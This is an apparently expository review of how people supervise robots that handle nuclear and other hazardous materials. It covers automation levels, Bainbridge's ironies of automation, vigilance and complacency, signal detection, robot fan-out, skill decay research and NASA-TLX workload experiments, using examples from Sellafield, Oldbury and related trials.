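# Supervising autonomous robots that handle hazardous materials: attention demands, skill loss and oversight design

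## Robots that handle hazardous materials and the work left to people

Nuclear sites, chemical-weapons plants and bomb-disposal teams use robots to handle material that would injure anyone who touched it or breathed it in. For most of the history of this work, a person has controlled the robot's every movement, usually from behind a wall or a thick window. Engineers now want robots to plan and do more of the work themselves. The operator of such a robot sets a goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers who study this kind of supervision ask what it demands of operators, and whether people who mostly watch can still do the job when the robot can't.

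Workers at the former nuclear power station at Oldbury, in the west of England, sort stored fuel element debris, the material that housed the nuclear fuel while the station ran. According to Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*, they wear full protective equipment and reach over thick walls with hand tools that have grippers on the end. Nuclear Restoration Services, which runs the site, is working on two possible replacements for this method there. It is trying out robotic arms that a person steers from a safer distance, and it leads Auto-SAS, a longer project to build a system that identifies, categorises and sorts mixed waste autonomously.

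A worker using the hand tool looks at a piece of metal, decides where it belongs and puts it there. If she switched to the steered arm, she would still do all three, but indirectly. If a robot then took over these tasks, her job would be to notice when it put a piece in the wrong place, perhaps hours after its previous mistake, and correct it. Nobody at Oldbury works like that yet, but Auto-SAS is a step in that direction.

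### Gloveboxes, hot cells and remote control

How close people can get to radioactive material depends largely on the kind of radiation. Plutonium dust gives off alpha radiation, which does harm mainly from inside the body, so the dust has to stay out of lungs and cuts. Operators handle it by hand in a glovebox, a sealed container with gloves built into the wall. Gamma radiation passes through gloves, so sites handle strong gamma sources in hot cells, heavily shielded rooms where machines do the work and people stay outside. *The challenge*, an older University of Birmingham overview of the British clean-up, describes an operator who watches a robot arm through 1.6 metres of lead glass, with poor depth perception, and moves each joint with its own switch. He has to judge from experience where the end of the arm will go.

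In teleoperation, a person directly controls the movements of a remote robot. Salivio (2026), in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, reports that an arm with six axes of movement can require specialist training and sustained concentration, which limits how many people can operate one. (RAICo is the Robotics and AI Collaboration, a joint programme of British nuclear organisations and the University of Manchester.) Arguments that automation burdens operators should take into account how demanding teleoperation already was.

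Robots are also moving into gloveboxes. Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some up to 60 years old, which can still hold contaminated pipework or sharp objects. In 2025 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, reported in *RrOBO* that a team had fitted a remotely controlled arm into two gloveboxes there. In the trial, engineers used the arm to do work that people normally do by hand, while operators gave support and feedback.

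Supervisory control goes further, with the machine planning and acting by itself while the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. To do this well, the person needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. For example, when a gripper in a hot cell has closed on a can by its rim, an operator may see the closed gripper clearly on a screen but not realize that the can will tip as soon as the arm lifts.

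### How person and computer divide the work

Operators of two robots that are both called "autonomous" may have very different jobs. In 1999, Endsley and David Kaber described automation more exactly by splitting a task into four functions: monitoring the system, generating possible plans, selecting one, and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function. They used the possible combinations to define ten levels of automation, from manual control, where the person does everything, to full automation, where the computer does everything and the person cannot intervene. Four of the levels in between cover most of the robots discussed here.

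| Level | Monitoring | Generating plans | Selecting a plan | Implementing it | With hazardous material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, action support | Both | Person | Person | Both | An arm copies the movement of the operator's hand |
| 3, batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer | The operator orders a stored movement, such as fetching a tool |
| 5, decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer | Software proposes a grasp and the operator accepts it or substitutes another |
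| 9, supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | The robot sorts waste while the operator watches |

In Endsley and Kaber's full list of automation levels, the person keeps a share of the monitoring from level 2 through level 9. At higher levels the computer takes over planning, choosing and moving, so the person still has to check the robot but no longer does the tasks that require knowing what it is doing.

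Actual robots fit these rows only roughly, and some move between rows during a job. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Role of Innovation in the Nuclear Back-End* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop on decommissioning and waste, lists three semi-autonomous arrangements already in place on nuclear sites, including in active hot cells. In "human-supervised autonomy", software plans the robot's actions and displays them in augmented reality or on a digital twin (a computer model of the robot and its surroundings), and the robot moves only after a person approves. In "shared control", the person steers with a controller that gives physical cues towards the path computed by the planning software. "Variable autonomy" lets the robot switch between autonomous control, shared control and plain teleoperation during a mission.

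With variable autonomy, the operator can resume control if the system has not responded within about 40 milliseconds of a button press. Working out what the arm was doing and what it should do next takes the operator much longer.

Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, argues that supervision becomes more intense and complicated as operations become more dangerous. At Li's highest level of supervised autonomy, people no longer watch the robot continuously, and it calls in a human expert when its own assessment indicates a need. This would greatly reduce the operator's workload, but it depends on the robot detecting its own mistakes, and a robot that has misread a scene may not call for help.

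### What the robots do at the end of 2026

Most of the robotic handling that British nuclear sites have announced is still teleoperated. At Sellafield, staff check for contamination by wiping paper filters over surfaces, taking hundreds of these swabs a day. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (February 2026) describes the first trial of a swabbing tool on a four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, in an area containing radioactive material. An operator moved a hand controller, software converted the movements into commands for Spot's arm, and the robot wiped the surface and brought back a sample of blue chalk, which stood in for contamination. The trial suggests that a person can swab through a robot, but it did not test autonomy or involve a real spill.

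*How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* reports that Sellafield Ltd will now move its four-legged robots from trials into routine operation. The company had already operated one from outside the site boundary in 2025. The robot arms on trial at Oldbury are also operated remotely. Tomorrow's World Today reports that the arm copies the movements of the operator's hand and that the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes on an object.

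Fixed automation makes different demands because it repeats a programmed sequence on items of known form, with very little to decide. Sellafield's new plant for repackaging plutonium appears to be of this kind. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test*, the plant has 50 fully automated gloveboxes in four lines, which have completed a twelve-month test programme. Sellafield plans to start operating the plant in 2029 and will put more than 30,000 packages through it. In a comparable case outside the nuclear industry, robotic equipment took apart mustard-filled shells at the chemical-weapons plant in Pueblo, Colorado, which finished its work in 2023.

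Machines are well suited to long runs of similar items, but the people watching them have little to do. At a hypothetical rate of one plutonium package in a thousand needing a person's help, the plant's operators would step in about thirty times in total, across four lines and however many years the work takes. They would get no other practice unless someone arranged it.

Autonomous robots have advanced furthest in inspection. *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), describes a 35-day trial in which an autonomous robot inspected the inside of JET, a fusion research machine that had recently shut down. PoliticsHome reports that a four-legged robot has autonomously gathered data for dismantling the reactors at the Trawsfynydd site in Wales. These successes are weak evidence about how well autonomous robots would handle materials,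 because a robot that only inspects has fewer ways to do damage than one that picks things up.

Auto-SAS is an attempt to bring that kind of autonomy to handling. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has committed up to £9.5 million to it over four years (*NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste*). Sensors will categorise each item, and robotic manipulators will pick it up and send it down the appropriate disposal route. At Oldbury, the system will separate low-level waste from the more radioactive intermediate-level waste. Sorting by hand is so hazardous that sites now treat all mixed waste as a higher, more expensive category, and the Authority hopes robotic sorting will save hundreds of millions of pounds. The first phase runs to August 2027 and should produce a working system in a non-radioactive setting, with testing from about the middle of that year. A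 demonstration on real waste at Oldbury will follow. The project therefore has no record yet of how often the robot makes mistakes or how well people catch them.

Sorting errors may be hard to catch. A supervisor can easily see a dropped can, but an intermediate-level item in the low-level bin looks like any other scrap. The supervisor would need an instrument to check the robot's decision, and if the robot erred because of a wrong reading from that same instrument, the supervisor will be misled too.

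Regulations also limit the use of autonomy. In most countries they often require the operator to be in complete control of a remote vehicle or tool, according to *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025), an article by engineers at the University of Manchester and the contractor Amentum. Regulators will have to settle whether a person who approves plans on a screen meets that requirement.

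### Why a mistake is hard to undo

When a factory robot jams, a technician can usually stop it, open the guard and free the part. Nobody enters a strong gamma field. People do enter areas where the danger is alpha contamination, but at Sellafield, according to the University of Birmingham, they wear a plastic suit with its own air supply, a thick leather overcoat to protect the suit from punctures, and many layers of gloves. Some areas go decades without anyone entering; Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK's most radioactive places* reports that a diver who entered a Sellafield fuel storage pond in December 2022 was the first person in it since 1958.

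Whoever corrects the robot's mistake will therefore often have to do it through the robot, or through a second one, with the same cameras and poor view. Records of old cells are often incomplete or out of date, and the Manchester and Amentum engineers cite work suggesting that the gap between the preliminary plan and the work actually required can reach 300%. They give two rules of thumb for deploying a robot, "do not make the situation worse" and "do not get stuck". A stuck robot becomes radioactive waste and may block the next machine. Even a robot that works perfectly may be left inside. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, whose experience the Nuclear Energy Agency summarises, could clean and reuse some of its four-legged robots, but gives Spot as an example of one left in place after a single use.

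Radiation also makes failure more likely because it damages electronics. An operator who takes over from a failed robot may find that the manual controls fail too, since they also depend on software. At one university laboratory, according to the same proceedings, the program that turns joystick commands into joint movements commonly crashes or freezes, for instance when the operator drives the arm close to certain awkward positions.

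Autonomy can still be worthwhile. The Nuclear Energy Agency's proceedings report that autonomous planning reduces collisions, dropped objects and damaged tools, because people find grasping and cutting slow and difficult to do by teleoperation. If that is right, robots will make fewer mistakes than their operators did, but a person who has been less involved in the job will have to deal with the mistakes the software could not handle.

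### Burden, attention and skill

Researchers have studied the resulting supervisory burden, declining attention and skill loss mostly in pilots, doctors and drivers. They have seldom studied these problems in work with hazardous materials, though one experiment involved plutonium containers.

Supervisory burden is the attention, effort and time needed to watch and correct robots. It does not necessarily fall when the robot does more. An operator who approves every grasp no longer moves the arm, but must inspect each plan closely enough to find a bad one. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have written a joint paper on artificial intelligence, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of it lists open questions: how much the supervisor must know about the system, how the supervisor will recognise the need to intervene, and how control passes to the person and back. According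 to the summary, there is also no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how often a supervisor should check.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, so when that risk is unknown, it is hard to tell complacency from reasonable trust. A second difficulty is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks* quotes the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority as calling Auto-SAS a stepping-stone to "the routine use of autonomous systems and continuous operations". A robot can sort waste all night, but if a person has to watch it, that person will work a night shift in which very little happens.

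Skill loss is the decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after a period without practising it. It matters most during a takeover, which starts when a person assumes control from the automation and ends when the automation is running again or the situation is safe. People who have been watching rather than controlling tend to be worse at detecting and recovering from failures, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In a hot cell, the person who takes over goes back to teleoperation, which needs specialist training.

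The industry wants people to be able to take over from robots, but it also wants to rely less on trained specialists. The Manchester and Amentum engineers hold that assisted robots must allow a seamless change to manual operation, so that people can recover from failures. RAICo has developed software that sits between operator and robot and corrects risky commands, and its developers expect it to dramatically reduce the training operators need. Salivio quotes a team leader at AWE Nuclear Security Technologies, one of the first organisations to assess the software, who hopes to avoid the cost of training and depending on "a pool of dedicated remote handling operators". But a site would want those specialists at the controls when the software fails with a robot arm halfway through a cut.

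## Theory: why watching is hard and why unused skill fades

Much of the research on supervising automation starts from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with two jobs, monitoring and taking over, and removes the practice that both require. Her argument was about process-plant control rooms, but most of it also applies to an operator supervising a robot from outside a hot cell.

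### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and the designer may give little thought to supporting them in those tasks. They watch the automatic system, and when it goes wrong they take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge asked what a person needs for this work and how they would get it.

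Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator changes a setting by hand with few actions, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. After a long spell of monitoring, an expert may therefore control the plant like a beginner. His clumsiness also makes the fault harder to diagnose. If a remote gripper drifts left just after he takes over, the cause could be a damaged joint or his own handling.

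The operator also needs to know the process well enough to devise a response when no procedure covers the situation. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought operators acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

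Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who must take over at once has very little information to act on. He also has less skill than usual, although he needs more because something is already wrong.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments by N. H. Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm broke. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller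 might apply more and more force to a stiffening joint, so that the arm seems to move normally until it seizes.

An operator will also struggle to check a computer's decisions if the site installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement the designer wanted to replace.

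These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. The supervisors of a prototype sorting robot that jammed every half hour would keep their skills, but they would get less practice as engineers fixed the jams. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

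A robot arm can usually stop, which is an advantage over many process plants. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An operator facing a stationary arm has time to work out what happened, which deals with the shortage of information, but he still has to move the arm eventually, and he is out of practice. Stopping is also less safe if the arm is holding a can half out of its slot.

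*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisits Bainbridge's argument and uses case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. Bainbridge offered few measurements, but judging how much her argument matters on a particular site requires knowing how far attention declines and how quickly skill fades.

### Two ways to miss more faults

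Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of a robot's sorting errors at the start of her watch and 70% two hours later. She may have become worse at telling errors from correct picks, or she may see errors as well as before but want to be surer before she stops the robot. Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish these two explanations.

The theory treats each pick as giving her an impression of how wrong it looks. Correct picks vary, and some look a bit odd. Errors look more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap. She stops the robot when the impression passes some mark, which researchers call her criterion. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, or d′:

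d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that she stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct picks that she stops by mistake. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(90%) is 1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05. At the start of her watch, with 90% hits and 2% false alarms, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.05), or about 3.3. The figures in this example are invented.

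| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | Criterion (standard deviations above the average correct pick) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90% | 2% | 2.05 | 3.3 |
| Later, if she is less sensitive | 70% | 2% | 2.05 | 2.6 |
| Later, if she is more reluctant | 70% | 0.25% | 2.81 | 3.3 |

In both later cases she misses three errors in ten. If her false alarms stay at 2%, her criterion has not moved, and errors have become harder for her to tell from correct picks. If her false alarms fall to about 0.25%, she can still tell them apart as well as before, but she has raised her criterion.

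Managers who see only the missed errors could easily choose the wrong remedy. A supervisor who has lost sensitivity may need a rest, a shorter watch or a clearer display. Urging her to stop the robot more readily would help her catch some of the errors she now misses, but she would also raise more false alarms than she did at the start. A rest might not help a supervisor who has become reluctant to stop the robot. She may need to hear how often it really errs, or to know that nobody will blame her for an unnecessary stop.

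Reluctance to stop the robot can also be reasonable. Suppose one item in a hundred is wrong and the supervisor considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. With a d′ of 3.3, her best criterion would be about 3.0, even higher than the reluctant supervisor's. If a miss were a hundred times worse, the best criterion would be about 1.7, and she would stop the robot for nearly 5% of its correct picks. Sites that handle hazardous material may well want a criterion close to the lower one. But supervisors see the disruption from each needless stop immediately, whereas the harm from a missed item may come years later, so experience will tend to raise their criterion.

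The example is also a reason for some caution about Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible", since a supervisor who catches 70% of errors still catches most of them. Whether that is good enough depends on what other safeguards would catch the rest.

### Exhausted watchers and bored ones

Researchers disagree about why detection declines. One explanation is that watching is hard work. A person has to keep comparing what she sees with what she should see, which uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies that fit this account, in which monitoring was stressful and mentally demanding.

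If depleted resources are the cause, detection should decline faster when errors are faint or items come quickly. A second task should worsen detection, and a proper rest should restore it. Supervisors should also report a high workload, even though they seem to be doing nothing.

In the underload account, by contrast, watching is hard because there is too little to do, so people put in less effort. If this is right, detection should decline most when events are sparse and repetitive, and a modest second task might help. A change of activity would do more good than a break spent sitting in an empty room.

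The mind-wandering account adds that people who stop paying attention to the task are thinking about something unrelated. According to Gouraud and colleagues, studies estimate that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time this way. It happens more in easy, familiar and long tasks. They also describe a study in which pilots in a simulator were more prone to mind-wandering at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. The pilots could have used the free time to plan ahead but tended to think about other things.

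Gouraud and colleagues also describe a theory of how a short lapse can grow. A person whose thoughts drift takes in less of what is in front of her, so her understanding of the situation goes out of date. The display then makes less sense to her and holds her attention less, so her thoughts drift again. If that is right, misses should come in runs, with normal performance in between, whereas a supervisor whose mental resources were running out should get steadily worse.

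Signal detection theory cannot settle this disagreement alone. Suppose that after two hours, the mind of the supervisor in the earlier example wanders 22% of the time, and she responds to nothing during those spells. Her hits fall from 90% to 70% and her false alarms from 2% to about 1.6%. The formula then gives a d′ of about 2.7, which looks like a loss of sensitivity, even though she detects errors as well as ever when she is paying attention. To distinguish lapses of attention from a real loss of sensitivity, a researcher would have to look at when the misses occur or ask people what they were thinking about.

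Gouraud and colleagues point out that theories of vigilance built on demanding work do not explain why minds wander more as automation increases. The objection is fair, but it does not rule those theories out, because people's minds may wander partly because they are tired. Different theories may also suit different jobs. Examining every piece of grey scrap on a screen for an eight-hour shift is hard work, whereas someone responsible for a line of automated gloveboxes that almost never stops is probably bored. Extra duties that would overload the scrap inspector might keep the glovebox supervisor alert. Experimenters have tested some of these predictions, mostly with tasks much simpler than either job.

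### Complacency is a different problem

The vigilance decrement develops over minutes or hours on watch, but automation complacency can be present from the first minute of a shift. A well-rested supervisor who is fully able to detect a fault may glance at the robot and turn to her paperwork because she remembers six months of perfect operation.

Supervisors tend to check reliable machines less because checks rarely find an error. Suppose a supervisor checks every pick a robot makes, and each check takes five seconds. If the robot gets one pick in a thousand wrong, it takes her about 83 minutes of checking to find each error. If it gets one in 100,000 wrong, it takes about 139 hours, or more than 17 eight-hour shifts. Gouraud and colleagues report that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure and trust the systems too much.

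Checking less counts as complacency only when the remaining risk justifies more checks, and a supervisor's own experience is a poor guide to that risk. Suppose she has watched a robot make 300 picks without an error. If errors occur independently, a robot with an error rate of one in 100 would do this only about 5% of the time, so she can be fairly confident that her robot's rate is lower. But a robot with a rate of one in 1,000 would do it 74% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 100,000 would nearly always do it. She cannot yet distinguish between these last two rates, although they differ by a factor of 100.

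Complacency also seems to depend on having something else to do. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gouraud and colleagues summarise, people missed more failures of an automated system when they also had two manual tasks than when watching it was their only task. The vigilance decrement occurs even when people have nothing else to do. This difference suggests that complacency depends mainly on where people direct their attention. Gouraud and colleagues propose that in a quiet control room a person's own thoughts may replace the other tasks. They admit that the causation could run the other way, with wandering thoughts leading people to check less.

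*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) groups complacency, reduced vigilance and loss of situation awareness as the out-of-the-loop phenomenon. The grouping is convenient for describing accidents, where it is often hard to tell which of the three occurred, but it is less useful for preventing accidents because each problem may need a different remedy. For example, more frequent breaks might restore a tired supervisor's attention but would not give a complacent supervisor any new reason to check.

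Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure to counter complacency, because operators would stop trusting the system. She also cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Supervisors who trust a robot too little could end up with the same extra work.

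### How many robots one person can look after

A more reliable robot leaves its supervisor with free time, and an obvious use for that time is supervising a second robot. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use two quantities to estimate fan-out, the maximum number of robots one person can supervise. Neglect time is the expected time a robot can be ignored before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the expected time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance.

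While one robot runs by itself, she can attend to others. The number of other robots that she can fit in is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the first robot gives

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. Each robot needs attention once every 15 minutes, so five robots at 3 minutes each take up all of the supervisor's time, leaving none to look up a drawing or answer the phone.

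Now suppose that each intervention takes her another 3 minutes, because she has to wait for camera views to load and remind herself what this robot was doing. She spends 6 minutes per intervention, and the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 6 + 1, or 3. Even that may be too high. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance can go on declining while the operator works out what is happening. If the extra 3 minutes come out of the 12 that the robot can be left alone, the cycle is still 15 minutes long and she can handle only two robots.

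Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots doing independent work. For a mixed team, they ask whether each robot can run alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A cutting robot that can run alone for only 4 minutes could share an operator with one robot that needs 3 minutes of attention, but not with two, which would need 6 minutes.

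Robots can also need help at the same time. Suppose that 12 and 3 minutes are averages and that the actual times vary at random. A standard queueing calculation for five such robots, with exponentially distributed times, shows that the operator is busy about 80% of the time. Yet each robot waits nearly 4 minutes on average for her attention, because sometimes two or three need her at once and sometimes none does. A manager who saw her idle for about 20% of her shift might wrongly conclude that she could supervise a sixth robot.

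The formula's treatment of failure is the part that fits hazardous material least well. Crandall and colleagues assume that a robot's performance declines gradually until a person restores it. But if a robot drops a can of powder, no amount of interaction time will reverse the spill. For such work, a site would have to define neglect time by the chance of serious error it was willing to accept. The formula also leaves the supervisor no time to look for errors the robot has not noticed. With five robots, she spends all her time responding to known needs, so an intermediate-level item in the low-level bin would probably stay there.

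Adding robots can therefore relieve boredom, but it also creates the competing tasks that go with complacency. With one robot, the supervisor in this example is occupied for 3 minutes in every 15 and may well be bored. With five she is never bored, and she gets more practice because the robots need her 20 times an hour instead of 4.

If engineers improve the robots, she loses that practice. Suppose neglect time rises from 12 minutes to an hour. The fan-out is 21 if interaction time stays at 3 minutes, but 11 if she is out of practice and needs 6. Crandall and colleagues treat interaction time as depending on the robot's autonomy and its interface, but over months it will also depend on how much skill the operator has kept.

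### How unused skill fades

In the classic estimate of skill loss, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, went without practice and then took a test. People tested on the day they finished training had lost almost nothing, while those tested more than a year later had lost over one standard deviation. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person performs worse than about 84% of people did when they finished training.

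These results do not give a timetable for skill loss. Only three came from gaps of more than a year, and the losses did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. People who returned after one to three months had lost less than people who returned after one to two weeks, presumably because different studies used different tasks. Most of the studies took place in laboratories.

An operator who takes over a remote arm has to steer the gripper, a continuous task in which he adjusts the movement as he goes. He may also have to remember a fixed procedure, such as the order in which to isolate a tool, release the grip and change modes. There are three reasons to expect the procedure to fade faster than the steering. First, a trainee makes dozens of small corrections in a minute of steering, so he practises each kind many times during training, but he performs each step of a procedure only once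 per run. Second, a continuous task may be more unified and so easier to remember as a whole. Third, a steering error can usually be corrected, whereas forgetting one step can spoil a procedure.

Arthur and colleagues expected skill to fade more on fixed-sequence tasks than on continuous ones, but found the reverse. People lost 0.71 standard deviations on fixed-sequence tasks and 1.04 on continuous ones. The researchers think an uneven mix of studies may explain this. They counted problem solving as a continuous task, along with steering and tracking, and 85 of the results for continuous tasks came from mainly mental work, compared with 24 for fixed sequences. Skill at mental tasks faded more overall, so including them may have made the loss on continuous tasks look greater than it is. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis, links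 fixed sequences with greater loss, as the theory would suggest.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reviewed this disagreement and tested the distinction on a larger set of studies. Skill at continuous tasks was retained better on measures that mixed speed with accuracy, but not on accuracy alone. He doubts the distinction is as useful as researchers once thought, because real jobs combine both kinds of task. He also considers it largely unresolved which skills fade fastest.

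The evidence is more consistent in showing that skill loss is greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.75 standard deviations for tasks that depend on strength and coordination and 1.15 for tasks that depend on perception, problem solving and decisions. These figures are averages over gaps in practice of every length, so they do not show how quickly either kind of skill fades. The other meta-analysis also associates greater mental demands with greater loss. An operator who has only watched for a year may therefore have more trouble working out what has gone wrong than moving the robot's arm, although taking over would require both.

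*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives the most recent estimates of how quickly skills that involve movement fade, based on 457 reports. People who did not use a skill lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel also drew on 457 sources, so the two works probably do not confirm each other independently. If remote handling follows the same pattern, an operator who returns after half a year may move the arm almost as fast as before but hit things more often, and a test that measured only speed would not detect the extra errors. The comparison between accuracy and speed is imperfect because people can trade one for the other, so someone who makes more errors may have chosen to hurry.

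The averages may also understate the loss that matters in a takeover. Tatel describes a psychologist who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained in 11 days. In early studies of this kind, people did badly on their first attempts after the gap but relearned much faster than they had first learned. If a retention test lasts several trials, this relearning raises the average score and hides some of the initial loss. Tatel contrasts riding a bicycle, where an early wobble rarely matters, with resuscitating a patient. Taking over a robot that is holding a can of plutonium is closer to resuscitation, since mistakes on the first attempt may cause harm.

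Arthur and colleagues found that skill loss was about twice as large when people were tested in different conditions from those they had trained in, though only four results involved such a change. An operator who trained on a sound robot with clear cameras will face such a change when taking over a faulty one, perhaps with one camera out.

Most of these studies followed people who had only just learned a task. Experienced teleoperators will probably lose less skill, because they have practised far beyond the point of passing a test, which psychologists call overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite Harry Bahrick's finding that people with earlier training kept a skill better than others who had scored just as well at the end of the course. When a site moves to supervised robots, a former teleoperator and a new recruit could pass the same assessment. If Bahrick's finding holds there, the recruit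 will lose the skill sooner, and managers may not notice until the recruit has to take over.

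## Experiments on the workload of operating and supervising remote robots

People who have both steered a robot arm and supervised one doing the same job tend to rate supervising as less demanding. Two experiments from 2026 found this, one with simulated lunar rocks and one with a swabbing task from the nuclear industry. The experiments are good evidence that steering a remote arm is hard. They are much weaker evidence that supervising one for a whole shift is easy, because the tasks took only minutes and neither experiment tested whether supervisors would notice a fault.

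### What novices can do with a remote arm

*Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning* (Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2017) reports a University of Birmingham experiment that compared people's steering with a semi-autonomous system. Ten people with no experience of the equipment used a gamepad to steer an industrial arm while watching it on camera displays.

In the first task they pressed three buttons in order with the arm. Each person made four attempts, the last two with recorded factory noise playing. An attempt failed if the arm hit something or missed its target. People succeeded in 95% of the quiet attempts and 87% of the noisy ones, and said that intermittent sounds distracted them. Their times improved significantly over the four attempts. Because everyone had practised twice before the noise began, the experiment may understate the effect of noise.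 The third button took longest, because people had to turn the gripper parallel to the ground and work out which joints to move.

The second task was to stack three wooden cubes, each 4 cm across. Each of the ten people had three attempts, all with noise, and the success rate was 74%. Only six people got faster, one of them partly. Many had trouble matching one camera view to another and drove the arm into things.

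The operator of the semi-autonomous system had much less to do, marking a cube on the camera image with a few mouse clicks. Software then tracked the cube, moved the gripper to it, stacked it and waited for the next instruction. The system stacked three cubes in 49.3 seconds on average, faster than the participants. It never hit anything, but it failed in two of its ten runs because the software lost track of a cube. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The experiment therefore shows that the system was faster, but leaves open which method is more reliable.

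Marturi and colleagues report workload ratings for the two tasks that participants had steered, but none from anyone supervising the robot. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that autonomy can also reduce operators' workload.

The Birmingham work is more informative about training. *Towards robotic decommissioning of legacy nuclear plant* (2016) describes early experiments there and reports that teleoperation is very difficult and very slow without significant training. Some people were much better at it than others, although practice narrowed the differences somewhat. Tests of spatial awareness may help predict who will do well. Talha's doctoral thesis, *Human factors issues in telerobotic decommissioning of legacy nuclear facilities* (2019), also reports large differences between people, and that vision-guided grasping can help the operator significantly.

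Novices can improve quickly but still be far from good enough. After a short introduction and a few attempts, the people stacking cubes still failed about one time in four. A site could use a spatial test to choose who takes over control of a robot, but someone who steers a robot well may not be good at monitoring one.

### How NASA-TLX turns six ratings into one score

Most of these experiments measured workload with NASA-TLX. After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to bad, so a low rating means the person thinks the task went well. The raw score is the average of the six ratings.

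The original version adds weights. The person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the weighted score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15.

The table applies both methods to the average ratings from Marturi and colleagues. The weights are invented.

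| Scale | Pressing buttons | Stacking cubes | Invented weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 57.5 | 71.5 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 53.5 | 60 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 57.5 | 58 | 2 |
| Performance | 40.5 | 45.5 | 3 |
| Effort | 50.5 | 71.5 | 4 |
| Frustration | 34.5 | 53 | 1 |
| **Raw score** | **49** | **60** | |
| **Weighted score** | **51** | **63** | |

The frustration ratings in this table are reconstructed. Marturi and colleagues print them as 6.9 and 10.6, but their totals add up only if those two figures are multiplied by five, so participants probably marked frustration on a 20-point scale. The researchers describe frustration as relatively low, but the corrected rating for stacking cubes is 53, above the performance rating and not far below time pressure.

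An average can also hide what kind of demand a person felt. A supervisor who rates all six NASA-TLX scales at 20 gets the same raw score, 20, as one who rates frustration at 70 and everything else at 10. The second supervisor's frustration might come from hours of watching a robot that never needed her help, but NASA-TLX has no scale for boredom.

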